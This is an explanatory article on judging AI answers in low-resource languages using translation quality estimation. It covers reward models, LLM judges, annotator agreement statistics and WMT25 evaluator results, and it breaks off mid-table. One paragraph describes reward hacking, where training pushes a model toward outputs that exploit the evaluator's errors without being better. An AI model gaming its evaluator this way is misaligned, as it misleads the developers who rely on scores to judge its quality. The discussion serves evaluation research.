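# What translation quality estimation shows about judging AI answers in low-resource languages

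## Quality estimation, reward models and the uses of a score

Quality estimation (QE) is the task of predicting how good a translation is from only the source text and the translation, without a reference (a human translation to compare it with). Machine translation researchers have worked on QE for years, mainly because references cost money, since somebody has to translate every test sentence by hand. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems now have much the same problem. Most questions people ask a language model come with no trusted answer, so a program has to judge the response without one.

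Developers mostly use reward models and large language model (LLM) judges for this. A reward model learns from human preferences to assign a numerical score to a prompt and response, and developers use that score to train or filter language models. An LLM judge is a general-purpose LLM prompted to score or compare outputs. The word "evaluator" covers any automatic system that scores or ranks outputs, including reward models, LLM judges and QE models.

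Evaluators need text in a language and, usually, human judgments of outputs in that language. For most languages, both are scarce. An evaluator will still score an answer in Maasai or Sinhala, and the score looks no different from one for English. Translation researchers ran into this problem early and have long checked their evaluators against human ratings. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has done this in its shared tasks since 2007. How much of their experience applies to AI answers depends on how similar the two kinds of scoring are and what people use the score for.

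### Scoring a translation without a reference

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, illustrate the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano", which means "We don't speak Italian". The translation under test, "I don't speak Spanish!", gets a score of 25%. It is fluent, so its faults (the wrong person, the wrong language and an added exclamation mark) can't be found by reading the English alone. A reference-based metric could find them by comparing the output with a human translation in English, but a QE model has no human translation to use and has to handle both languages.

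In a trained QE model, a figure like that 25% goes back to human ratings. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe the three protocols under which WMT had collected ratings up to 2024:

| Protocol | What the annotator does | Score | WMT data up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment (DA) | Gives one overall rating; mostly non-expert raters | 0 to 100, higher is better | 2015–2023, nearly 50 language pairs |
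| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Professional translators mark error spans and classify them by severity and category | Computed: generally 1 point per minor error and 5 per major error, lower is better | From 2020, seven language pairs |
| Error span annotation (ESA) | Expert raters mark errors as minor or major, then give an overall rating | 0 to 100, higher is better | 2024 only |

An annotator who marked "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor one would give the Italian example 11 MQM points. Under ESA, the annotator could mark the same spans but would then set a slider with points at 0% ("broken"), 33% ("flawed"), 66% ("good") and 100% ("perfect"). Because judgments of translation quality are subjective, a DA score is normally the mean of at least three people's ratings (Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues, 2025, *When LLMs Struggle*).

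The choice of human rating protocol can change how well an evaluator appears to perform. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared the automatic metrics from WMT's 2020 task with new MQM ratings instead of the original WMT ones, and found that the ranking of the metrics changed completely. So a claim that an evaluator "agrees with humans" is incomplete without the protocol. In low-resource languages there is often little choice of protocol. Sindhujan and colleagues point out that MQM is often not viable there because there is too little annotated data, and the seven MQM language pairs up to 2024 involve only English, German, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Japanese.

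*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes COMETKiwi, a QE model entered in that year's WMT task that learns to score translations from human ratings. The model joins the translation and the source sentence into one input and passes it through a multilingual encoder, a network already trained on text in many languages that turns each piece of a word into a list of numbers. It then takes a learned weighted sum of the encoder's layers and feeds the numbers at the first position, which represent the whole input, into a small two-layer network that outputs a single score ŷ. Training reduces the squared error ½(y − ŷ)² between that score and the human rating y.

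Rei and colleagues first trained on 657,000 DA ratings in 24 language pairs, using reference translations as extra training material, and then continued training on sources and translations alone. For some pairs with no official training data, they added 500 rated examples each. With one of their encoders, this raised the rank correlation with human ratings for Pashto to English from 0.623 to 0.650. They could not do the same for English to Yoruba because nobody had released any rated examples for that pair.

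MetricX-25 is built in the same general way, on a much larger base model. Juraska and colleagues took Gemma 3, an open-weight Google LLM with 12 billion parameters, converted it into an encoder and added a regression head, a layer that outputs a number. They then trained it on ratings in two stages. The first used DA ratings rescaled to a common mean and spread. The second used equal parts of MQM and DA ratings, with the DA ratings converted to the MQM scale and a label in the input for the type of score to predict. In both stages they added artificial bad translations, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because WMT's data has too few translations like these for the model to learn from.

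Gemma 3 supports over 140 languages, while the DA ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs. For the rest, MetricX-25 depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which skill learned from labelled data in some languages carries over to languages without such data. This transfer makes it possible to offer an evaluator for a language that nobody has rated, but the poor correlations for low-resource languages at WMT25 are a reason to test it before relying on it.

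### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model is usually trained on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard construction. Developers attach a small linear layer to a language model to produce one number, r, from the model's final hidden state. They score both responses and train the model to give the preferred one a higher score.

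The formula behind the adjustment is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each item a strength p greater than zero and sets the chance that a beats b at p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being the annotator's choice. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point.

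Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to both changes nothing. And since the two responses in a training pair normally answer the same prompt, the added constant can be a different one for every prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two Portuguese answers the scores 4 and 3, and gives equally good Quechua versions of those answers 1 and 0. Both pairs imply the same 73%, so both fit the annotators' choices equally well, and nothing in the comparisons would correct the three-point gap between the languages. (A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so its gaps will not be arbitrary. But the loss does nothing to hold them at zero.)

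Preference comparisons are limited to responses to the same prompt partly by custom. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that nothing in the theory requires this limit. It argues for comparing responses to different prompts because, under its assumptions, they tend to differ more in quality, so annotators label them more reliably. Comparing Quechua answers with Portuguese ones would link the score scales of the two languages, but the annotators would need to read both.

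A single reward score is not the probability that a response is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step to convert scores into probabilities for any use that needs a measure of confidence, such as blocking unsafe answers.

An LLM judge, by contrast, needs no scoring layer and no special training on ratings. A developer gives a general model an instruction, often with a rubric, and reads the verdict from the text it generates. The verdict may be a score for one response, a choice between two, or a yes or no, and the model often writes out its reasoning first.

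In practice the categories overlap. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained models in 72 languages to write out their reasoning and then a score, as an LLM judge does, but call them reward models. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) includes COMETKiwi, MetricX, a reward model and an LLM judge in one set of tools for checking translated text. The category name is therefore a poor guide to choosing an evaluator. It is more useful to know which human judgments went into the score and in which languages people made them.

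### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled examples, though the two shortages do not always go together. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers that use the term and found limited consensus on what qualifies, as well as several separate ways a language can be short of resources.

In one experiment, *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) classifies languages with fewer than 10 million native speakers as low-resource, including Danish and Finnish. Sindhujan and colleagues classify languages by the data available for evaluating translations. Their low-resource group includes Hindi and Estonian, which they describe as mid-resource for machine translation itself but short of rated translations. Hindi would be in the top class by number of speakers.

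Results within one study can differ just as much. When Sindhujan and colleagues fine-tuned a COMETKiwi model on their eight "low-resource" pairs together, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.86 for Estonian to English and 0.34 for English to Telugu. Some of that gap may come from the test sets, which differ in difficulty. Still, a finding about "low-resource languages" in general is weak evidence about any one of them, and a finding about Danish is hardly evidence about Tigrinya. Readers need to know how much text in the language was used to train the base model, and how many human judgments in it were used to train the evaluator.

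### How far the parallel holds

A QE model computes score(source, translation), and a reward model computes score(prompt, response). Both read an input and an output, without a reference, and return a number that should match human opinion. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that people who build translation metrics and people who build reward models face the same choices and failures, and should learn from each other. They mostly do not, and in Gehrmann's count, citations from one field to the other made up fewer than 10% of the total.

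Gehrmann also tried COMETKiwi on the translation part of a multilingual benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick which of two translations people rated higher. On the hard pairs from English into Chinese, the 2022 COMETKiwi model, with 550 million parameters, was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. From Chinese into English, it was right 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o. This reversal is a good argument for testing each direction separately. The experiment shows that old QE models can do one part of a reward model's job, judging translations, but it tested only English, German and Chinese, none of which is short of data.

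Conversely, *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) trains a translation evaluator as a reward model because human ratings are noisy. Even in high-quality MQM data, rank correlations between annotators are only 0.2 to 0.45, so a model that fits the exact scores also fits much of the noise. A version of *ReMedy* built on the same encoder as COMET-22, which is trained by regression, was about three percentage points better at identifying which of two translation systems people preferred, and 0.9 points better on single translations. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the Bradley-Terry method suits translations as well as chatbot answers.

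Translations and AI answers are less alike in what counts as a right answer. A source text fixes the meaning of its translation, so any two good translations of "Non parliamo italiano" will be close to each other. A question such as how to prepare for a job interview allows many good answers with little in common. Kreutzer and colleagues want developers of multilingual models to adopt the habits of translation research, but they concede that for this reason not every method will transfer equally well. They found that the share of comparisons ending in a tie ranged from 27% to 43% across languages in the 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models.

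According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), reward models are oversensitive and give different scores to equally good answers. Gehrmann adds that a reward model often has to judge matters besides quality, such as whether a refusal was correct, where the right verdict depends on the deployer's policy. Kreutzer and colleagues, however, expect the gap to narrow as tests for language models move towards coding and mathematics, where the criteria are tighter and closer to those of translation.

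The labels also differ, since QE models learn from absolute ratings and reward models learn from comparisons. Ratings can be turned into comparisons, but not the reverse, because we can't infer from "a is better than b" whether both are good or both are useless. Tan and Monz made their preference pairs from ordinary WMT ratings by taking two translations of the same source and preferring the one with the higher rating. They also used the size of the gap between the ratings as the margin by which the better translation should outscore the other.

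Their experiments also show that a model trained without ratings has no fixed scale for its scores. With the ranking loss alone, the scores kept growing during training, so Tan and Monz had to penalise any score above 3 or below −3. They then convert the scores to a range from 0 to 1, using a setting that spreads them as evenly as possible. This conversion doesn't tie a 0.7 to a level of quality that a human rater would recognise, even though the results look like percentages. A QE model fitted to human ratings does start with scores tied to quality in this way, at least in the languages those ratings covered.

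### Four uses of a score

How much these differences matter depends on how the scores are used. Somebody who wants to know which of two models is better in Swahili can average each model's scores over many outputs, so that random errors cancel. Researchers call this judging at the system level. It requires that the remaining errors do not favour one system.

Comparing models by score also requires enough outputs, and the number varies by language. When Kreutzer and colleagues compared two models with an LLM judge, a few Hebrew prompts were enough to separate them, while 300 Chinese prompts were not. More prompts will not remove a bias, however. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) describes one way a bias can arise. A translation model trained on data selected with COMETKiwi may later score well on COMETKiwi because it has learned features that raise the score but that people do not care about.

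Ranking single answers is harder than ranking systems, because errors don't average out over many examples. A chatbot might generate eight answers to one question and show the user the one with the highest score. This segment-level judging requires pairwise accuracy within a prompt, which is the share of output pairs in which the evaluator gives the higher score to the output that humans prefer. An error that shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally doesn't affect this accuracy. But an evaluator that ranks systems well may still rank single answers poorly. On WMT's 2024 English-to-German data, MetricX-25 scored about 86% on the system-level measure of agreement with people and about 55% on the segment-level measure. The two measures treat close calls differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the segment-level figure is far too low to rely on for individual cases.

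Filtering by threshold uses the absolute score. A developer discards every answer below a cut-off, or sends it to a human reviewer, and the share that passes is the acceptance rate. The score must therefore represent the same quality on every prompt and in every language, which pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee. The reward model in the Portuguese and Quechua example ranks the answers identically in both languages, yet a cut-off at 2 would accept both Portuguese answers and reject both Quechua ones. A developer would have to measure such shifts in each language, since a leaderboard is unlikely to reveal them. Gehrmann notes that reward-model benchmarks report how often the model finds the best answer and leave calibration out.

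Training is the most demanding use of a score. The language model repeatedly writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Discretizing Reward Models* points out that common training algorithms use the normalised difference between a reward and a baseline. In the widely used GRPO algorithm, the baseline is the average score of several answers to the same prompt, so a constant shift in scores between languages cancels out. Training can therefore tolerate this fault, which would ruin a filter. But if all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, normalisation enlarges meaningless differences in their scores, and the model learns from them.

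Reward hacking is a more serious danger. Training reinforces whatever raises the model's score, including outputs that exploit the evaluator's mistakes without being any better. The score therefore has to stay accurate on outputs unlike any that the evaluator learned from, and a test on ordinary answers can't establish this. If an evaluator overrates fluent Yoruba that doesn't answer the question, such answers may be too rare in a test set to affect the evaluator's measured accuracy but become common after a few thousand training updates.

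## Collecting human judgments and measuring annotator agreement

Finding out whether an evaluator works in a language requires comparing its scores with the judgments of people who read that language, even if it has done well in other languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers chose which translation systems human annotators would assess. For most languages, they combined LLM judges with trained metrics. Nobody had established that those evaluators were reliable for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so for these languages the organisers instead used chrF++, which counts the short character and word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation.

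Open-ended answers rarely come with a reference, so a developer needs a few hundred real outputs in the target language that people have judged and that are kept out of the evaluator's training data. Every later check compares the evaluator with these judgments, so any mistake in them will look like a mistake by the evaluator.

### Recruiting and training annotators

Someone judging a translation must read both languages, while someone judging an answer needs only one but often has to know the subject too. Either kind of person can be hard to find for small languages. For *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023), Wang, Adelani and colleagues collected ratings for 13 language pairs, nearly all involving an African language such as Hausa, Igbo, Luo or Twi, and had to drop other pairs for lack of evaluators. At least two bilingual native speakers with a bachelor's degree rated each translation. These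 non-experts found full MQM hard to learn, so Wang and colleagues simplified it. To rate how well a translation keeps the meaning, an annotator marks additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated words, then gives a score from 0 to 100, with written descriptions at 0, 34, 67 and 100. Each annotator practised on 20 examples, and the group then discussed its inconsistencies.

Wang and colleagues report high average correlations between annotators, 0.797 for meaning and 0.748 for fluency, but they had already removed the translations on which annotators differed by more than 34 points. Such a filter produces high correlations by itself. If two people picked every score at random between 0 and 100, their ratings would have a correlation of zero. If every item on which they differed by more than 34 points were then removed, the remaining 56% would have a correlation of about 0.75. This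 doesn't mean the annotators guessed, but the 0.797 figure doesn't show how closely two speakers agree before the data is filtered.

In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the simplified scheme for a larger dataset, SSA-MTE, which has over 63,000 ratings for 13 African language pairs. They tested candidate annotators on 22 translations, two of them repeats. They looked for scores that contradicted the marked errors, such as a 100 for a translation with a mistake, and for repeats whose scores differed by 5 points or more. For each language pair, they hired the two best candidates, whose scores also had to be within 20 points of each other more than 80% of the time. They paid around $590 for 3,300 ratings, or 18 cents each. At that rate, three ratings for each of 1,000 outputs would cost about $540, though a long chatbot answer takes more time to judge than a sentence of news.

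Both annotators then rated the same 300 translations, and their scores correlated at 0.757 for Twi, 0.406 for Hausa and 0.249 for Zulu, so passing the test did not guarantee agreement afterwards. The low correlation in Zulu is probably due partly to the quality of the translations, which Li and colleagues note generally scored well. When almost every translation deserves a score between 80 and 100, two annotators will usually be within 20 points of each other even if they rank the translations quite differently. Li and colleagues left Zulu, Igbo and Lingala out of their test data because agreement fell below their minimum, a sensible decision that a developer can also make after paying for 600 ratings.

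For South Asian languages, Sindhujan and colleagues used WMT ratings of translations from English into Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, and from Nepali and Sinhala into English. Their version of the annotation guidelines describes five bands of scores. A translation in the 31–50 band has some of the keywords but many grammatical errors, while one in the 71–90 band is clear and has all the keywords. These descriptions help annotators use the scale in the same way. Each final score is the average of three people's ratings. Anyone who publishes averages should also publish the individual ratings, because a translation rated 10, 50 and 90 has the same average as one rated 50 by everyone.

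### Ratings, comparisons and control items

Some annotators are stricter than others. Wang et al. and Li et al. both correct for this by converting each rating to a z-score, which is the rating minus that annotator's mean, divided by that annotator's standard deviation. A 60 from someone who averages 50 then counts as better than a 75 from someone who averages 80. The correction is fair only if the annotators saw outputs of similar quality. It also removes the average level, so if a developer normalises each language separately, a language with terrible outputs and one with excellent outputs will both average zero. Anyone who plans to filter by threshold should therefore keep the raw scores.

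Comparisons avoid the problem of strictness, since the annotator only has to say which of two outputs is better. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues in which annotators marked the errors in two translations side by side. These annotators agreed more often about which translation was better, and recognised translations of equal quality more reliably, than annotators who worked on one translation at a time. Working side by side is probably best for AI answers too, since showing two answers together and asking for a score for each gives both a comparison and an absolute rating.

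Almaghout and colleagues also report that AI assistance makes annotation cheaper. In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, annotators who started from automatically marked errors ended up with 1.6 marked spans per segment instead of 0.5, and the budget fell by 24%. But using such annotations to test an evaluator is risky, because annotators may adopt some of the machine's mistakes, and a similar evaluator will then appear more accurate than it is.

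Some items should go to every annotator, because agreement can only be measured on outputs that more than one person has judged. In *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), a project on translating whole documents, three native speakers of each of five African languages rated 80 documents, 30 of which they had in common. *AfriGuard* (2026), which labels text in African languages as safe or unsafe, also used three native speakers per language. Where agreement was low, its coordinators asked the annotators to review their labels without telling them which were disputed. Agreement on safe versus unsafe then became almost perfect. Such a review may well improve the labels, but first-round agreement better measures how difficult the task is for people working alone.

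### Agreement at WMT25

WMT's 2025 human evaluation covered 16 language pairs. Annotators used ESA for 14 of them and MQM for the other two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. Every translation in the ESA pairs received two independent judgments. To save money, the organisers left out the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed least. Every annotator of a language pair also had to complete control tasks, which have no official right answers but show how strict and consistent each annotator is compared with the others. These tasks replaced the quality checks of earlier years, which Kocmi and colleagues considered expensive and unreliable.

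Microsoft supplied 40 professional translators and linguists for Japanese, while the company Toloka supplied four paid crowd workers each for Maasai and Bhojpuri. Based on the average time per judgment, the annotation took about 110 hours for Maasai and 190 for Bhojpuri. Kocmi and colleagues list only one annotator each for English to Czech and Czech to German, so they could not calculate agreement on the control items for those pairs.

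Kocmi and colleagues measured agreement on scores, as the correlation between annotators on the control items. Lavie and colleagues measured agreement on error spans, by treating the second set of annotations as if it were an automatic system and comparing it with the first. Their measure is character F1, which combines two shares: how many of the characters marked in the second set were also marked in the first, and the reverse. A character counts half if the two annotators disagree about whether the error was minor or major. The results for five of the languages, all translated from English, differ widely:

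| Target language | Annotators | Correlation of scores | Character F1 on error spans | Lowest and highest average score of a system or human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 93.41 | 0.5 to 9.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 57.44 | 1.7 to 94.9 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 77.96 | 0.9 to 78.5 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 38.18 | 10.5 to 87.5 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 12.04 | 67.8 to 89.2 |

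Maasai has the highest agreement on spans and the lowest on scores. Lavie and colleagues found that annotators often marked the whole Maasai segment as one error, frequently because the system had made up text unrelated to the source. When both annotators mark nearly everything, their spans must overlap. If each annotator marked the same fixed share of the characters at random, the expected F1 would be about equal to that share, so two people who each marked 93% of the text would reach an F1 of about 93. The automatic system with the best average on this task also had its highest F1 in Maasai, at 35.35, perhaps for the same reason.

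The low correlation of the Maasai scores has a related cause. Correlation depends on how much the outputs differ in quality compared with how much the annotators' ratings vary by chance. Almost all the Maasai outputs scored close to zero, so most of the remaining differences were due to chance. The Japanese translations had a similar problem because most of them were good. The Bhojpuri and Arabic outputs ranged from useless to very good, and two people can easily agree about differences that large. The correlation of 0.85 in Bhojpuri shows that annotators can tell usable translations from broken ones. To find out whether they can also tell good translations from slightly better ones, a developer should remove the outputs that both annotators scored below 10 and recalculate the correlation.

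The Maasai results also call for caution because the professional human translation averaged only 9.6 out of 100. The translation may have been bad, or the annotators may have rejected nearly everything they saw. Both explanations fit an F1 of 93. A few control items of known quality would help to tell them apart, such as a careful translation approved by a third speaker and a deliberately spoiled one.

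Annotators can agree reasonably well and still be wrong. An MT researcher who reviewed the Serbian annotations for Kocmi and colleagues found that annotators had failed to mark words that don't exist in Serbian and had marked correct passages as errors. These problems weren't apparent from the Serbian figures, a correlation of 0.57 and an F1 of 59.95.

For labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly all items get the same label. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators each call 95% of answers unacceptable, choosing at random. They will agree on about 90.5% of answers, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa will be zero. *I play of the cello* (2026), a study of unnatural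 phrasing that language models carry over from one language to another, reports agreement between 74% and 98% across its languages. In one set of Japanese sentences, kappa was zero despite high agreement, because every item had the same preferred answer. Such a set can't be used to test whether annotators would recognise the other kind of item, so a kappa of zero there doesn't prove that they were careless.

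Almaghout and colleagues found the opposite of the Maasai pattern on a test set of long web texts in 70 language pairs, where professional annotators agreed less in the low-resource pairs. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls when one annotator is consistently stricter. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, but on WMT data from 2023 alpha was well below that for English to German and Chinese to English, two high-resource pairs. Some LLMs have been found to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but this is less impressive when human agreement is very low, as it can be on hard texts.

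### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Even a perfect evaluator would not agree completely with imperfect ratings. To calculate how high it could score, treat each rating as the true quality of the output plus a random error, and assume that the two annotators' errors are equally large on average and unrelated to each other. The correlation r between the annotators is then the share of the variation in their ratings that comes from true quality:

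r = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

An evaluator that returned the true quality every time would correlate with one annotator at √r. If the annotators correlate at 0.5, this ceiling is √0.5, or 0.71. Averaging the ratings of several annotators raises it, because their errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k annotators:

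r(k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three annotators and r = 0.5, this is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the ceiling is √0.75, or 0.87. A fourth annotator would raise it only to 0.89. The agreement that Li and colleagues measured in five languages gives these ceilings:

| Language | Correlation between two annotators | Ceiling against one rating | Ceiling against the mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 0.757 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
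| Yoruba | 0.567 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.486 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Hausa | 0.406 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Zulu | 0.249 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

An evaluator that correlates with single ratings at 0.6 would thus be close to perfect in Hausa but have much room for improvement in Twi. Comparing the raw correlations would hide this. The agreement figure should also match the test data. Li and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.862 for Twi, but that is the reliability of two annotators' average, which the Spearman-Brown formula gives when the reliability of a single rating is 0.757. Since each translation in their test set has only one rating, the ceiling there is √0.757 rather than √0.862.

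These ceilings are estimates, and an evaluator can exceed them. One of Li and colleagues' models correlates with the Kinyarwanda test ratings at 0.79, well above the estimated ceiling of 0.70, most likely because they cleaned the data after measuring agreement. Among other things, they removed translations with a high human rating but little overlap with the reference, and those with a low rating but high overlap. This probably removed some careless ratings, but it also left a test set that suits automatic evaluators. To get a ceiling that applies to the test set, a developer should measure agreement on a random sample of the cleaned test set.

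Annotator mistakes also limit the accuracy an evaluator can score on pairwise comparisons. Suppose each annotator picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). A perfect evaluator would match one annotator on 80% of pairs and the majority of three on about 90%. An evaluator that was right 90% of the time would match one annotator on only 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). So if the test set has one judgment per pair, an evaluator with a pairwise accuracy of 74% may be quite good.

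The calculation also works backwards, from agreement to accuracy. If two equally good annotators agree on a share A of pairs, each is right with probability (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, which may not hold. If two Yoruba speakers both prefer a confident answer with a wrong medical dosage because neither can check it, they will agree and both be wrong. Shared mistakes make the annotators look more accurate than they are, and an evaluator that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

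### Published agreement on AI answers in other languages

Outside English, far fewer agreement figures have been published for preferences between AI answers than for translation, and most of them concern large languages. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, people compared 300 pairs of Chinese answers and agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, compared with the usual 60–75% for such data. By the formula above, 80% agreement means that each annotator was right about 89% of the time, while 60–75% would mean 72–85%. Agreement between a person and an LLM in the same study was as high as 90%. This might be because the LLM was better at the task than the average annotator, or because people and LLMs like the same superficial features, and we can't tell which from agreement figures alone.

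Many studies have no baseline for agreement between humans. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) checked an LLM judge against one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese on about 100 comparisons per language. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66, and the study concludes that the judge is a reliable proxy for human judgment. But with only one annotator per language, there is no way to tell whether two Korean speakers would have agreed more or less often than the judge and the annotator did. When neither called a tie, the judge and the annotator chose the same winner 88–93% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about whether two answers were equally good, so it makes sense to report ties separately.

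*MEDAL* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of chatbot conversations, reports agreement only for the languages that had two annotators. The two annotators' overall scores were within one point of each other 84% of the time in English and 68% in Chinese. This is a generous measure, since random ratings on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. Anugraha and colleagues had 20 annotators for 12 languages in their human evaluation, so unless some people worked in more than one language, several languages had only one annotator, and agreement could not be measured for them. They complain that existing human evaluation data is often poorly documented and uses inconsistent criteria.

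*Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (2025) includes a smaller language, Valencian. People rated sentences written by a small Llama model, and their agreement with the majority was 0.75 in English and Dutch, 0.80 in Spanish and 0.95 in Valencian. The Valencian sentences may have been easier to reject, as in Maasai, since Valencian speakers are unlikely to be better judges and the model's English sentences tended to show more common sense than those in the other languages.

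If no agreement figure has been published, a developer can measure one by having two people independently judge the same pairs of answers. Judging more pairs makes the figure more precise. If the annotators agree on 80% of 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and the ceiling for a perfect evaluator could be from 81% to 95%. With 300 pairs, the margin shrinks to 4.5 points, and the ceiling is between about 86% and 92%.

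## Testing whether translation evaluators transfer to languages without training data

Once a developer has reliable human judgments in a language, the next step is to compare the evaluator's scores with them. Most evaluators were trained without any ratings in a given low-resource language, so any accuracy they have there comes from cross-lingual transfer. Translation researchers have tested this transfer most thoroughly, and their results depend heavily on the language and on whether the evaluator is ranking systems or single translations.

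### How a score carries over to an unrated language

We can write the output of a trained QE model such as COMETKiwi as

score = f(g(source, translation))

where g is the multilingual encoder, which typically learned by filling in words that the developers had hidden, and f is the scoring layer. Suppose the ratings include Hindi but not Bhojpuri, a related language of northern India and Nepal. From the Hindi ratings, f learns which of the numbers produced by g go with a bad translation. If g turns a Bhojpuri translation that has lost a "not" into roughly the same numbers as a Hindi translation with the same fault, f will give it a low score too. (In practice the ratings usually adjust g as well, and those adjustments affect every language.)

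Encoders develop such shared representations because they process all languages with the same parameters and the same vocabulary of word pieces. Related languages have more of these pieces in common when they also share a script, as Hindi and Bhojpuri do. Hindi and Urdu are very close in speech but have almost no pieces in common because they use different scripts. But a common script isn't enough. Maasai uses the Latin alphabet, yet few of its words resemble those of English or any other language with many ratings.

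Tokenisation, the splitting of text into pieces, causes further problems. Developers choose the vocabulary by how often strings occur in the training text, so a common English word is usually one piece, while a word in a rare language may break into single letters. The model then has to build meaning from fragments it has rarely seen together. When Sindhujan and colleagues analysed the errors LLMs made on their South Asian and Estonian data, they found problems with tokenisation, names and transliterated words. In their tests, LLMs that were only prompted did worse than encoders fine-tuned on ratings.

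How well an evaluator transfers to a new language probably depends most on how much text in that language its base model was trained on, since an encoder that has seen none has little basis for judging translations. XLM-RoBERTa, the encoder behind many QE models, was trained on text in 100 languages, including Nepali and Sinhala but not Bhojpuri or Maasai. Developers of commercial LLMs rarely publish comparable lists, so testing is the only way to find out how well those models work in a given language.

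A model can also appear to transfer by recognising the language and predicting its usual score. This reduces the average error in training, but it doesn't help to choose between two translations of the same sentence. Lavie and colleagues note that trained evaluators tend to follow the distribution of scores in each language, and so are likely to give lower scores to translations into low-resource languages.

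TransQuest, a model built on XLM-RoBERTa, did well in WMT's 2020 QE task, which included translations from Nepali and Sinhala into English. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) lists it among the winners of the earliest WMT competitions for QE models. However, the organisers of the 2020 task had released several thousand training ratings for each of those two language pairs. The results showed that a few thousand ratings can be enough for a language the encoder already covers, which is a much easier case than a language with no ratings and hardly any text.

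### Ranking systems and ranking single translations at WMT25

WMT25 was a harder test. Its 16 language pairs included two languages new to WMT, Bhojpuri and Maasai, and its source texts were long and deliberately difficult. Lavie and colleagues compared the human ratings with those of 48 evaluators: nine baselines, 27 entries from research teams and 12 general LLMs. They prompted each LLM to answer with only a whole number from 0 to 100.

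At the system level they used soft pairwise accuracy. For every pair of translation systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value, which is low if system A is clearly better than system B, near 0.5 if they are about equal and near 1 if B is clearly better. The same test on the evaluator's scores gives another p-value. The evaluator's credit for the pair is

1 − |p(human) − p(evaluator)|

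and its final result is the average over all pairs. If people find A clearly better (p = 0.02) and the evaluator has A only slightly ahead (p = 0.30), the credit is 0.72. If the evaluator has B clearly ahead (p = 0.98), the credit is only 0.04.

At the segment level, the organisers compared translations of the same source text. With about 20 systems per language pair, each text gives around 190 pairs of translations. An evaluator gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the same translation as the human annotator did, or if both score the two as tied. Automatic scores are rarely exactly equal, so the organisers counted differences below a threshold as ties, choosing the threshold that gave each evaluator its best accuracy.

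The averages below cover the 14 language pairs that had references, which leaves out Maasai and Italian:

| Evaluator | Reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, 2025) | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2, built on GPT-4.1 mini | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
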